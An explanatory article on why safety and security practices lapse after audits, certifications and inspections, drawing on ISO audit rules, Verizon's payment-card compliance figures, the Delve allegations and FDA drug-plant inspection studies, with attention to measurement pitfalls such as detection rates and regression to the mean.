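# How safety practices decay after a compliance milestone, and what competition does to them

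## Compliance milestones and the ways practice can fall short after them

A compliance milestone is a dated event, such as the award of a certificate, an official approval or a passed assessment, at which someone judges that an organisation meets a safety standard. Backsliding is any decline in the organisation's safety practices after that date, whatever the cause. Researchers have looked for it in drug plants, hospitals, restaurants and nuclear reactors. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence companies, some of which have policies that call for stated safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability or risk. Much of the debate is about whether competition causes backsliding, since a company that has passed its assessment may spend less money or time on safety for fear that rivals will overtake it.

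A compliance milestone certifies less than people tend to assume. An assessor compares some of an organisation's practices, on particular days, with a written standard. The assessor's judgement does not cover other practices, other days or hazards that the standard omits. The sample can be very small. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, senior managers at the US nuclear regulator once estimated that its inspectors witness or evaluate about 5% of a plant's activities in a year.

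Some milestones happen only once, and an official who signs off the fire doors of a new building may never come back. The most familiar repeating milestone is certification to a management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), such as ISO 9001 for quality. Private certification bodies audit the organisation and issue a certificate for three years. During those years they carry out surveillance audits, which are usually partial checks of whether the organisation still meets the standard. The German certifier TÜV NORD CERT does these audits at least once per calendar year, the first within twelve months of certification, and requires clients to report major changes beforehand. A medical-device audit programme described by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar cycle of initial, surveillance and repeat audits.

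Accreditors have argued over the dates on certificates. Some certifiers had been issuing one-year certificates, partly to make sure clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) requires a certificate to show the three-year cycle, but allows it to state that its validity depends on yearly surveillance.

The International Accreditation Forum's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety Management Systems* (2023) sets the starting figures for how long certification audits take. (The Forum ran a mutual recognition arrangement among accreditation bodies, which check that certifiers are competent; Global ACI replaced it in January 2026, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 27001*, a vendor's guide.) An initial quality audit of an organisation with 276 to 425 people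 starts from ten auditor-days of eight hours. Surveillance takes about a third of that each year, and recertification takes about two-thirds of the time a new initial audit would need. A factory with 300 staff, who together work roughly 66,000 days a year, would therefore get ten auditor-days at first, a little over three in each of the next two years, and six or seven at renewal.

Certifiers may cut the starting figure for audit time by up to 30%, and one accepted ground is the "maturity" of the management system. In a quality audit, they need to observe only one shift, provided they record why they skipped the others. Occupational safety audits must initially cover one shift during office hours and one outside them, but in later cycles the certifier may drop the second shift from surveillance audits if it considers the system mature. Audits can therefore become less thorough as practices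 have more time to lapse.

Repeating an audit raises the chance of catching a deficient control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any given deficient control is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit. Over three annual audits it rises to 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, if the deficiency persists and the auditor draws a fresh sample each year. An auditor who checks the same eight controls every year has only about a 40% chance of catching a randomly placed deficiency over the three years, because they never check the other twelve.

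### Four patterns in one factory

Imagine the factory with 300 staff makes relief valves for boilers. Its written procedure requires workers to hold every valve at test pressure for sixty seconds and record the result on a form. The test bench also electronically logs how long each valve is actually under pressure. The auditor does not ask to see this log, and the factory gets its certificate.

Decoupling means holding a certificate for practices that the organisation never fully carried out. Workers at the factory have always given each valve about twenty-five seconds and written "sixty" on the form, and the auditor reads the forms. Boiral (2007) found a milder version in nine organisations certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, where people's daily practice differed from what managers said about the system. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation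 from Certification*, found that certified facilities as a whole did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard well did better. Researchers cannot tell from such a comparison whether a practice never existed or lapsed early, unless they follow facilities from before certification.

Decay happens when people stop carrying out a practice as they once did, while the written rule stays the same. Here the factory starts with the full sixty seconds. Then experienced testers leave, newcomers copy whoever is at the bench, and the average falls to fifty-two seconds after six months and forty-three after a year, without anyone having decided to cut the time. Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, shock, and renewal*, looked for this pattern in FDA inspection data on drug plants and found it widespread.

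In approved loosening, protection falls because someone relaxes the rule itself, often in small steps that a regulator accepts. For example, an aviation authority may let an airline lengthen the interval between maintenance checks. The factory points to a good run of results and shortens the hold from sixty seconds to forty-five, then to thirty, and the certifier accepts both revisions. Thirty seconds may be enough, and the original sixty may have been a guess, but protection has still fallen by the original standard. Because workers obey the rule throughout, counting violations won't reveal the change.

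Inspection-timed compliance is practice that improves when people expect or are undergoing an inspection, and declines afterwards. In this version, the workers hold valves for thirty seconds most of the year and for sixty in the weeks around the audit.

The bench log would look roughly like this in each case (the figures are invented, and give average seconds under pressure):

| Pattern | Certification audit | Month 6 | Month 11 | Surveillance audit, month 12 | Written rule |
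|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 60 throughout |
| Decay | 60 | 52 | 44 | 43 | 60 throughout |
| Approved loosening | 60 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 60, then 45, then 30 |
| Inspection-timed compliance | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 throughout |

An auditor who visited only in the two audit months, read the forms and watched the bench for an hour would have a fair chance of noticing decay. With inspection-timed compliance, the auditor would see a perfect record, and with approved loosening, full conformity with the current rule. Detecting decoupling would depend on whether the workers behaved normally while the auditor watched.

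Telling these patterns apart requires other data. Bench logs from before certification distinguish decoupling from decay, and the revision history of the written procedure shows any approved loosening. Decay and inspection-timed compliance are harder to tell apart because regular audits can produce a saw-tooth pattern in both. Practice improves after an audit if the audit is correcting decay, but before it if people are preparing for it. In the second case, a surprise audit will also find worse practice than an expected one.

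Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, made that last comparison using health inspections in Las Vegas, where inspectors often check several restaurants during one visit to a casino or shopping mall. The visit surprises the first restaurant, but the others have probably heard about it by the time the inspector reaches them. Makofske compared 1,312 restaurants with themselves over 8,375 inspections and found that a restaurant had 31% more critical violations when it was inspected first than when it was inspected later. The difference was concentrated in violations that staff could fix quickly, as one would expect if they were tidying up while the inspector was next door.

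Inspector fatigue probably doesn't explain the 31% gap. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, did find fatigue among food inspectors, who cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day. But that effect is small by comparison, and Makofske's own checks also pointed away from fatigue.

### Why backsliding is hard to measure

Few organisations have anything as convenient as the bench log, so most studies have to work from inspectors' records. The trouble with these is a simple identity:

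violations found = violations present × chance of detection

Suppose a plant has 40 violations and inspectors detect half of them, or 20. If the detection rate falls to 30%, they find 12, so recorded violations drop by 40% even though the actual number has not changed. If the actual number also rises to 60, inspectors find 18, which is still fewer than the original 20 even though the plant has 50% more violations.

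The share of violations that inspectors detect varies for ordinary reasons. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, statistically modeled more than a thousand reactor inspections, allowing for missed violations, partly to study how detection rates varied between inspectors. In Florida, Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that an inspector new to a restaurant reported 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, probably because people look harder at a place they have not seen before. A certifier that changes auditors between the first and second surveillance audits could therefore make safety practice appear to decline when it has not, while keeping the same auditor could hide a real decline. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimated that inspectors would find 11%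 more violations if the effects of their daily schedules were removed and the extra vigilance that follows a bad inspection elsewhere were doubled.

Separating the two terms of the identity requires a change that affects only one of them. The earlier paper *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) found such a change when Florida gave its inspectors handheld computers that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations, where the old paper form had listed 55 broad categories. Restaurants did not know that the device was coming, so their hygiene at the first visit with it should have been the same as under the paper form. Violations found rose by 11.3%, which Jin and Lee attribute to detection. Each further use of the device then lowered the count by 5.4%. They treat this figure as an upper bound on restaurants' improvement in response, because inspectors may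 also have relaxed a little once they expected cleaner kitchens.

A clean report has the same weakness. Suppose half of all factories violate a standard and an audit catches half of the violators. Out of 100 factories, 75 get a clean report, and 25 of those are violators. A clean report is still some evidence of compliance, but how much depends on the auditor. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a game-theoretic model, notes that when an inspector's effort affects accuracy, the likelihood of a clean audit depends on that effort as well as on the firm's conduct.

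Regression to the mean can look like backsliding even when detection is constant. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, describe it as the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by ones closer to the average, and note that it is more noticeable when researchers follow up only the cases they selected on a first measurement. A milestone selects in this way. Suppose many identical factories each have 6, 10 or 14 lapses on any given day, with equal probability, and the pass mark is 10 or fewer. Two-thirds pass, with an average of 8 lapses. At the next visit, the factories that passed average 10, so their lapses seem to have risen by a quarter since certification even though no factory has changed.

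Enforcement, by contrast, usually targets the worst performers, which creates an illusion of improvement. Authorities put red-light cameras at the worst junctions, and *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* points out that these junctions are likely to have fewer violations and crashes at the next count with or without a camera. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners likewise inspect under 1% of the workplaces they oversee and favour those with high past injury rates, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). Because the inspected workplaces are unrepresentative, inspection correlates with poor safety in the raw data, which masks any good that inspections do.

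Researchers studying OSHA have avoided this problem in two ways. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* uses an injury-rate cutoff above which OSHA gave workplaces priority for inspection. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff are similar except in their chance of being inspected. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* uses a subset of inspections that OSHA assigned at random.

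Another approach is to count outcomes, such as accidents, recalls and disease outbreaks, instead of violations. A company can tidy up for an inspector, but these outcomes are much harder to hide. They are also rare. Suppose the valve factory has one recall every ten years on average, and its risk doubles the day after certification. It would still have about a 55% chance of getting through the next three years without a recall, compared with 74% if the risk had not changed. A single factory's record is therefore nearly useless, and a study needs a great many factories. Jin and Lee could use outbreaks of foodborne illness to check their Florida results because they had a whole state's restaurants to draw on, and even then only 4.5% of county-fortnights had an outbreak. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* describes statistical analysis of severe nuclear accidents as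 hardly feasible.

Minor incidents are more common, but someone has to report them, and operators may not. Reporting can also increase because of a safety programme. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, judged that some programmes had probably led workers to report more of their injuries, which makes a workplace look more dangerous than it is.

### Three kinds of pressure

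Even if someone establishes that the valve factory cut its tests from sixty seconds to thirty, they still have to find out why, and studies often fail to separate three possible causes. Competitive pressure is the incentive to save money or time on safety because rivals may otherwise win customers, funding or a technical lead. Financial distress is a shortage of money, whatever the cause; a monopoly with a bad loan can lay off its testers. Internal production pressure comes from quotas, backlogs and deadlines inside the organisation. A public hospital with full wards faces a lot of it and may have no competitors. Ibanez and Toffel's 2017 review of earlier research includes evidence that long periods of excessive workload erode the quality of service, which can happen without competition.

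In principle, each pressure can be identified separately. Competitive pressure should rise when a rival enters the market or cuts its prices, financial distress when debts fall due, and production pressure when orders arrive faster than the factory can test valves. In practice they occur together. For example, a price war reduces the factory's margins, and its managers respond with higher quotas. A study that holds profits and workload constant will then remove the part of competition's effect that operates through them, but one that ignores them may attribute the effects of a recession to competition.

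The same review lists competition among the certifiers themselves, along with who pays for the inspection, as influences on how closely inspection firms look. This competition affects the chance that lapses are detected, so it can change a factory's record even when its workers' practices stay the same.

The clearest case for studying competitive pressure would be a well-funded company racing a rival to launch. A lack of money could not explain its shortcuts, though the launch date would still put its staff under deadline pressure.

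## Software and payment security: compliance on the day and through the year

Payment-card security has a record similar to the valve factory's bench log. Firms that handle card data have to show every year that they meet a security standard. At some firms, an assessor also checks before the annual assessment, which can catch controls that have lapsed since the firm last passed. Verizon, an American telecoms company that sells these assessments, began publishing its findings in 2010.

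The rules are in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the major card brands created in 2004 by merging their separate programmes. Its twelve requirements cover areas such as firewalls, encryption, physical access and regular security testing. Each breaks down into many smaller controls, such as installing critical security patches within a month of their release. The PCI Security Standards Council maintains the standard but leaves enforcement to others. An assessment typically lasts a week or two and covers a sample of sites and devices. Verizon wrote in its 2015 report, in a passage quoted by Digital Transactions, that passing proves only that the firm could "demonstrate compliance at that moment".

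According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), the earlier check, which Verizon calls an interim assessment, takes place several months before the annual one and exposes firms that attend to their controls only at the end of the cycle. But Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) treats the same figure as the share of firms that passed the annual assessment at the first attempt. A firm assessed months ahead is probably in its everyday state, while one making its first attempt at the annual assessment has had time to prepare. Reuters' *Majority of Global Merchants Fall Short on Card Data Security Compliance* reported that most firms tended to upgrade their security only as the annual check approached. If some interim results come from first attempts, they probably overstate how well firms comply during the rest of the year.

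### Verizon's figures

Verizon reports two measures. "Full compliance" is the share of organisations with every applicable control in place at the interim assessment. The "control gap" is the average share of controls missing, counting fully compliant organisations as zero.

| Year | Full compliance | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| 2013 | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| 2014 | 37.1% | 7.4% |
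| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.5% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Nearly all of these organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so most appear to have fallen out of compliance. The series ends in 2023 because assessors switched to PCI DSS 4.0, a new version of the standard, in 2024, so later figures would measure compliance with different rules.

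Sources differ on two entries in the table. People often date the 20% figure to 2014 because it comes from the report that Verizon (2015) announced, saying that nearly 80% of businesses failed their interim assessment. Verizon's later charts assign it to 2013 and give 37.1% for 2014. For 2017, Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported 52.5%, but the 2024 edition of Verizon's report gives 52.2%.

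Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* (2015) also measured backsliding more directly, finding that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after a successful validation. In eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches*, a Verizon manager describing the finding gave the interval as six months.

The table uses the same definition of full compliance throughout, but the sample of firms changes. Before the 2018 data, the figures covered only Verizon's own clients. Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) was the first edition to add other assessors' clients, in the same year that full compliance fell by almost 16 percentage points. Verizon remarked that the other assessors' data "also show lower full compliance", which could mean lower than the year before or lower than among its own clients. The following year's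 data came from Verizon and five outside contributors, according to Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020).

The regional mix of the sample could also change the headline figure substantially. In 2018, 69.6% of organisations in the Asia-Pacific region were fully compliant, compared with 20.4% in the Americas. A sample split evenly between those two regions would average 45%. With three firms from the Americas for every one from Asia-Pacific, the average would be about 33%, even if no firm's compliance had changed.

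The samples have also shrunk. Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year around 2017, and the 2019 figure rests on 334, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*. For 2022 and 2023, Verizon gives the number of requirements checked (15,680 and 29,120) rather than the number of assessments. Its percentages are consistent with 11 of 34 firms being fully compliant in 2022 and 9 of 63 in 2023. Even if these were random samples, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 49% for 2022 and from 8% to 25% for 2023, so the apparent halving may be partly chance. Verizon's own explanation is that firms were busy preparing for the new version of the standard.

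Verizon's samples are not random. The company says it does not know what proportion of the world's assessments it sees, does not claim that they are representative, and concedes that "bias undoubtedly exists". Firms that have an interim assessment may be unusually careful, or unusually worried about failing the real one. Verizon also has a commercial reason to find that compliance is hard to keep up. In its 2019 edition, it told firms in the Americas that there was "more than a 75% chance" they needed support, just after reporting that about 80% of them fell short. This interest casts more doubt on the level of the figures than on the trend, since Verizon was selling the same services in 2016, when it reported its best result.

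### All or nothing

Full compliance is a harsh measure, because a firm that misses one control counts the same as a firm that misses fifty. Suppose the standard has 250 controls, and each is in place with a probability of 99.5%, independently of the others. The chance that a firm has all of them is

0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29

so only about 29% of firms would be fully compliant, although the average firm would be missing little more than one control. At 99.8% reliability the figure would be 61%. A slip of three controls in a thousand would thus be enough to produce a fall as large as the one between 2016 and 2019. The length of the standard matters too. If its authors added 50 controls and firms kept to all of them as reliably as before, at 99.5%, full compliance would drop from 29% to 22% without any practice getting worse.

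The firms that failed Verizon's interim assessments were missing many controls on average. The 2017 summary puts their average control gap at 13.0% in 2016, which would be about 32 of 250 controls. In 2019 the average across all firms, including those that passed, was 7.7%. If failures at that rate had been independent, almost no firm would have passed all 250 controls, but 27.9% did, so the failures must have been concentrated in some firms.

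The two measures also show different trends. Between 2016 and 2019 both got worse, though the control gap rose by only 1.9 percentage points while full compliance halved. Between 2019 and 2023 full compliance halved again, but the control gap shrank from 7.7% to 4.5%, which means that more firms were missing at least one control but on average they were missing fewer. The claim that payment security deteriorated over those four years therefore depends on using full compliance, the stricter measure.

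The control gap also has a weakness, because it counts every control equally. A missing firewall rule and a missing policy document each add one to the total, though only the missing firewall rule would matter to a thief. So neither measure shows how much protection was lost.

Verizon's more detailed results are consistent with decay. Requirement 11, regular security testing, had the lowest rate of full compliance of the twelve requirements in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023 only 47.6% of organisations met all of it, compared with 90.5% for encrypting card data in transit. Encryption mostly keeps working once set up, but people have to keep repeating the tests. In the same year 96.9% of organisations had documented their firewall policies properly, but only 76.9% met every part of the control on implementing firewall and router configurations. Only 72.3% fully met the control on keeping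 an inventory of systems covered by the standard.

A control can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Verizon gives the example of a firm that properly keeps card data on a separate part of its network when it is assessed. The separation later fails because of an ordinary change, such as opening a branch, installing a Wi-Fi router or changing a business partner, and nobody has the job of checking that it still holds.

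Even so, an interim failure after an earlier pass does not prove decay. The first assessor may have missed the problem, or the firm may have connected a new system that never had the control. Regression to the mean also plays a part. Verizon's averages also mix decay with compliance timed to inspections. A better test would follow each control in the same firms through several interim and final assessments. A control present at each final assessment but missing at each interim one would suggest inspection-timed compliance, while one that goes missing and stays missing would suggest decay.

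### Were the breached firms non-compliant?

Verizon also investigated nearly 300 payment-card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and found that none of the organisations was fully compliant at the time. People have taken this to mean that firms that stay compliant are safe.

Chance cannot explain the result. The share of firms found fully compliant at interim assessments in those years ranged from 11.1% to 55.4%. If breaches had struck firms at random and investigators had judged compliance as assessors do, between 30 and 165 of the breached firms should have been fully compliant. So either compliance protects firms, or the breached firms and the assessed firms are not comparable.

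The results of assessments and breach investigations are probably not comparable. An assessor has a week or two and works from samples, while an investigator knows that something went wrong and can follow the evidence the intruder left. In the identity from the previous section, the chance of detection is therefore much higher after a breach, and under an all-or-nothing rule one missing control is enough to make a firm non-compliant. In the example with 250 controls, 71% of firms would be missing at least one, and a sufficiently thorough investigator would find it whether or not it had anything to do with the theft. Some of the breached firms may also never have passed an assessment.

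Verizon found that 80.1% of the organisations it examined after a breach between 2010 and 2016 did not comply with the requirement to protect stored card data, compared with 23.0% at interim assessments in 2016. Poor protection of that data might well have led to breaches. But in the 2016–2018 breach data, 75% of organisations also failed the requirement to restrict physical access, compared with only about 15% at interim assessments in 2016, and locks and visitor badges have little to do with most thefts over the internet. This second gap suggests that breached firms are worse run in general or that investigators are stricter across the board, and probably both.

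Poor record-keeping also makes it harder to find the cause of a breach. In 28.7% of the 2016–2018 investigations, Verizon could not trace the breach to a specific unmet requirement, mainly because too little evidence survived. The standard requires firms to keep logs, so a firm with inadequate logs is non-compliant even if nobody knows how the thieves got in.

The best-known ambiguous case is the 2013 breach at Target, an American retailer. Thieves began taking card data from its tills in late November and stole about 40 million card numbers. Gregg Steinhafel, then the chief executive, said that Target had been certified as meeting the payment-card standard that September. The certificate and the breach are consistent with Target's controls lapsing within about two months, with the assessor missing an existing weakness, and with Target meeting the standard and being robbed anyway.

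Verizon's way of counting would not help to choose between them. In 2019 it wrote that it had never investigated a breach at an organisation that was "truly PCI DSS compliant", even where there was a signed attestation. If investigators can overrule a certificate after a breach, no breach at a certified firm will ever count against the claim. A fair test would use only assessments completed before the breach, or give investigators a mixture of breached and unbreached systems without telling them which were breached. Until someone does that, the finding is decent evidence that breached firms tend to have poor security, but weak evidence about how much protection full compliance gives.

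### Certificates for practices that nobody carried out

Everything so far assumes that firms had the controls in place when they passed. In cases of decoupling, they never had them, and a later assessor who finds the controls missing will wrongly conclude that they lapsed.

Averages can hide decoupling, so it mattered that Aravind and Christmann looked separately at the ISO 14001 facilities that had implemented the standard well. Suppose that 40 out of 100 certified factories follow the standard and pollute 10% less as a result, while the other 60 only keep up the paperwork and pollute as much as before. The average certified factory is then 4% cleaner, which could easily be lost in statistical noise. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the standard did not work, even though most of the factories had not followed it. The standard may not deserve all the credit for the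 good implementers' better results, though, because well-managed factories may both implement standards properly and pollute less for other reasons.

Software companies mostly deal with two other documents, a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Business customers often ask for these before handing over data, but neither is a test of whether a product is secure.

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. The company describes its own system and chooses the controls, and the auditor judges them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, while availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three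 to twelve months, so it has some chance of catching decay. It lists any failures the auditor found, but a company can still receive a favourable opinion if there are only a few.

Type 2 testing usually relies on samples. Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day, but fails to do so for 2% of them. An auditor who checks 25 randomly chosen departures has a 1 − 0.98²⁵, or roughly 40%, chance of finding at least one failure. The report also doesn't cover anything after the testing period ends. A customer who relies in November on a report covering January to June is assuming that the controls kept working for another five months.

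ISO 27001 certifies a company's management system for information security. The company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks and selects controls. It may leave out controls from the standard's reference list if it can justify doing so. Certification auditors then check that the system meets the standard and examine samples of the controls in operation, with surveillance audits in the years between renewals. A valid certificate may cover only one office or product. Unlike a SOC 2 Type 2 report, it doesn't usually show the customer how individual controls performed.

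The allegations that surfaced against Delve in March 2026 were serious because both documents depend on someone examining the evidence. Delve, a start-up, sells compliance-automation software, which collects evidence for audits and can run automated control checks. The anonymous DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant, and that the audit firms then rubber-stamped the results. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers working from a leaked internal spreadsheet. The group said 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the client's name and logo changed.

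Delve denies the allegations. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. In a video on 3 April, its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", and Kaushik said they relied on fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context (The Tech, 2026). Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its programme. Kocalar described this as "parting ways".

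Templates could explain much of the repetition, because companies that use the same software and cloud provider will have similar controls, and auditors aren't expected to write a new description of each one. But DeepDelver also alleged that conclusions were written before the tests took place, which templates could not explain. If that happened, the certificates would be no evidence that the controls had ever existed, and any later "decline" at those companies would be meaningless. Even so, some of Delve's clients may have run their controls properly and received a worthless report about them.

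Delve promoted itself as the fastest platform, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a growing risk that compliance automation will move faster than independent checking. It adds that if the certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones that face legal trouble. The auditors' working papers would be the natural place to check for flaws, since they should record which evidence was tested and when.

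## Drug plants and hospitals: decline between inspections

Drug plant inspections are a better source for studying decay than Verizon's samples, because one regulator, the FDA, has inspected thousands of plants repeatedly and doesn't sell them anything. The FDA requires plants that make medicines for Americans to follow current good manufacturing practice, a set of minimum standards covering ten areas, including staff, equipment, laboratory work and records. The standards exist because a company can test only a few vials from a batch, so patients who get the rest depend on the plant having controlled every step.

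The rules are broad, so FDA investigators have a lot of discretion. The agency puts the result of each visit in one of three classes:

- **No action indicated:** investigators found nothing objectionable, or nothing that justified going further.
- **Voluntary action indicated:** they found objectionable conditions, but the FDA won't take or recommend regulatory action, and the plant decides what to do about them.
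- **Official action indicated:** the FDA will recommend sanctions, which range from a warning letter to seizing products or prosecuting the company.

DCAT's *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections* reports US Government Accountability Office findings that most plants have deficiencies too small to justify regulatory action. A plant doesn't receive a certificate after a routine inspection, but either of the two milder results works much like one. The plant keeps producing, and investigators typically return in a year or two, according to the Gies College of Business (2025).

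### Time since the last inspection

Anand, Gray and Siemsen used FDA records to follow individual plants through successive inspections and test whether plants do worse the longer they go without one. Their model uses the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, so each doubling of the gap has the same effect, whether from six months to a year or from two years to four. They therefore assumed that practice slips fastest soon after an inspection.

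*Decay, shock, and renewal* reports that decay was widespread among drug plants, but significantly worse at some than at others. FDA inspections halted the decay, an effect the researchers call "external renewal".

The model also let the effect of time vary with the plant's previous inspection result. Anand, Gray and Siemsen's *Erratum* (2020) corrects one of these estimates from −0.037 to 0.037. Judging by its label, the estimate seems to apply to plants whose last result was "voluntary action". If higher values in the model mean worse results, these plants declined slightly faster than the comparison plants, not more slowly as the original table implied. The difference is small with either sign, since doubling the time between inspections changes this term by only 0.037 × ln 2, or about 0.026. The correction doesn't affect the main finding.

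An earlier draft paper by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, gives more reason for caution. It examined 14,162 FDA inspections of 3,753 plants between 1990 and 2003. The average gap between inspections was about 500 days, but the longest was over 5,000. Official action was more likely after a longer gap, even when the researchers controlled for the plant's products, its previous result and the investigator. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they added plant fixed effects, which essentially compare each plant only with itself.

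Long gaps between inspections can go with bad results even when no plant has got worse. Suppose the FDA visits a good plant every year and a bad one every three years, and neither plant changes. A researcher who compared the two might conclude that plants decay between inspections, but comparing each plant with itself over time would show no decline.

The loss of statistical significance doesn't prove that there was no decay, however. Macher and colleagues looked only at whether a visit ended in official action, so they would have missed a plant that worsened from "no action" to "voluntary action". They also added fixed effects only for the most frequently inspected plants, and their description of this step can't be right. They say that 337 plants had at least 35 inspections each. Even with only one inspection at each of the other 3,416 plants, the total would exceed 15,000, which is more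 inspections than they had in their data.

The FDA's choice of when to inspect creates another problem. If it returns sooner to plants that worry it, the most compliant plants will have the longest gaps between inspections, and a study will underestimate decay. When Macher and colleagues collected their data, the law required an inspection at least every two years, though the FDA often missed this deadline. The FDA now schedules inspections by risk, based partly on a plant's compliance history and the time since its last inspection. But it cautions on its public data page that years without an inspection do not necessarily mean less confidence in a plant.

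Differences between investigators also make this record less reliable. Macher and colleagues estimated that the strictest investigator was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to find grounds for official action. If strict and lenient investigators are equally likely to visit after short and long gaps, these differences add noise without creating a false trend. The FDA does try to vary who visits a plant.

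A researcher who finds worse inspection results at a drug plant usually can't find out whether its medicines got worse too. Harm to patients would be a useful check, as outbreaks of foodborne illness were in Florida, but KFF Health News' *Tainted Drugs* found that no government agency tracks illnesses from contaminated drugs unless they are linked to a major outbreak among hospital patients. Drug companies also don't have to disclose which plant made which product.

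### Process entropy

Anand, Gray and Siemsen call the drift away from routines "process entropy". In physics, entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and it tends to rise in a system left to itself. The analogy works because there is only one way to follow a procedure exactly and many ways to depart from it, so most unplanned changes will be departures.

At a plant that fills vials with an injectable drug, for example, the procedure might require operators to disinfect their gloves every fifteen minutes.

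1. An operator skips a round when the line is running late. Nothing bad happens, because contamination is rare even with dirty gloves, so the operator skips more rounds.
2. The operator leaves after training a replacement, who learns the job by watching and never sees the full routine.
3. The supervisor who would once have noticed is busy preparing to make a new product.
4. An FDA investigator watches the line and cites the plant. Managers retrain everyone, and the gloves are clean again for a while.

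The inspection data show only how much time has passed and what the investigators concluded. They are consistent with inspections putting routines back in order, but they don't record skipped rounds, departures or distracted supervisors, so the steps in between are inferences, though sensible ones. In the University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand attributed the drift to people becoming "complacent about following steps". He added that drug companies have to develop new features while keeping existing products consistent, and that these goals can conflict.

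A plant's inspection results could worsen even if its safety practices had not decayed. Equipment wears out even when everyone follows the routine. The standard can also rise, because the word "current" in "current good manufacturing practice" means that the FDA expects companies to keep up with better methods. A plant that changed nothing for five years might therefore do worse at its next inspection.

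How far practice falls depends on what happens between inspections. Suppose a plant has 100 routines and each has a 1% chance of lapsing in any month. If nobody repairs them, about 89 will still be working after a year and 79 after two. Now suppose managers find and repair a tenth of the lapsed routines each month. The number in working order then levels off at about 91, the point at which repairs keep pace with lapses:

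0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91

Even weak internal checks can turn a continuing decline into a small, stable shortfall. Differences in these checks might explain why practices decayed more at some plants than at others. The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing reported that the plants with the best records had internal compliance checks, and senior managers who treated routines as non-negotiable even under serious cost or delivery pressure.

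Firms with several plants also showed less decay than those with only one, according to a commentary by the economist Richard Manning in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014). A larger firm may be able to send people from one site to inspect another, but it may also have more money or simpler production at each site. Manning pointed out that the study couldn't show how to avoid lapses. Its data were also too limited to compare plants outside the United States and Europe, although production was growing fast in Asia.

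### Mergers and acquisitions

Anand, Gray and Siemsen used changes of ownership to study how disruptions affect a plant between inspections. Mergers, in which two companies combine, appeared to cause decay, while acquisitions, in which one company buys another, appeared to halt it.

Anand attributed the difference to mergers leaving people unsure who is in charge and how things are done. Staff worry about losing their jobs, and managers have to combine or drop product lines. In an acquisition, he said, a healthier and usually larger company tends to buy a weaker one. If the buyer has better quality control, it can bring the plant up to its own standard. Siemsen concluded that the FDA should inspect a plant whenever it goes through a merger.

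The merger finding is fairly persuasive because a merger has a known date and is unlikely to be a response to slipping routines on one production line. The acquisition finding is less persuasive. If companies tend to sell plants after a bad spell, some of those plants would have improved under any owner, through regression to the mean. Buyers can also inspect a plant before buying it and may avoid those they don't think they can fix.

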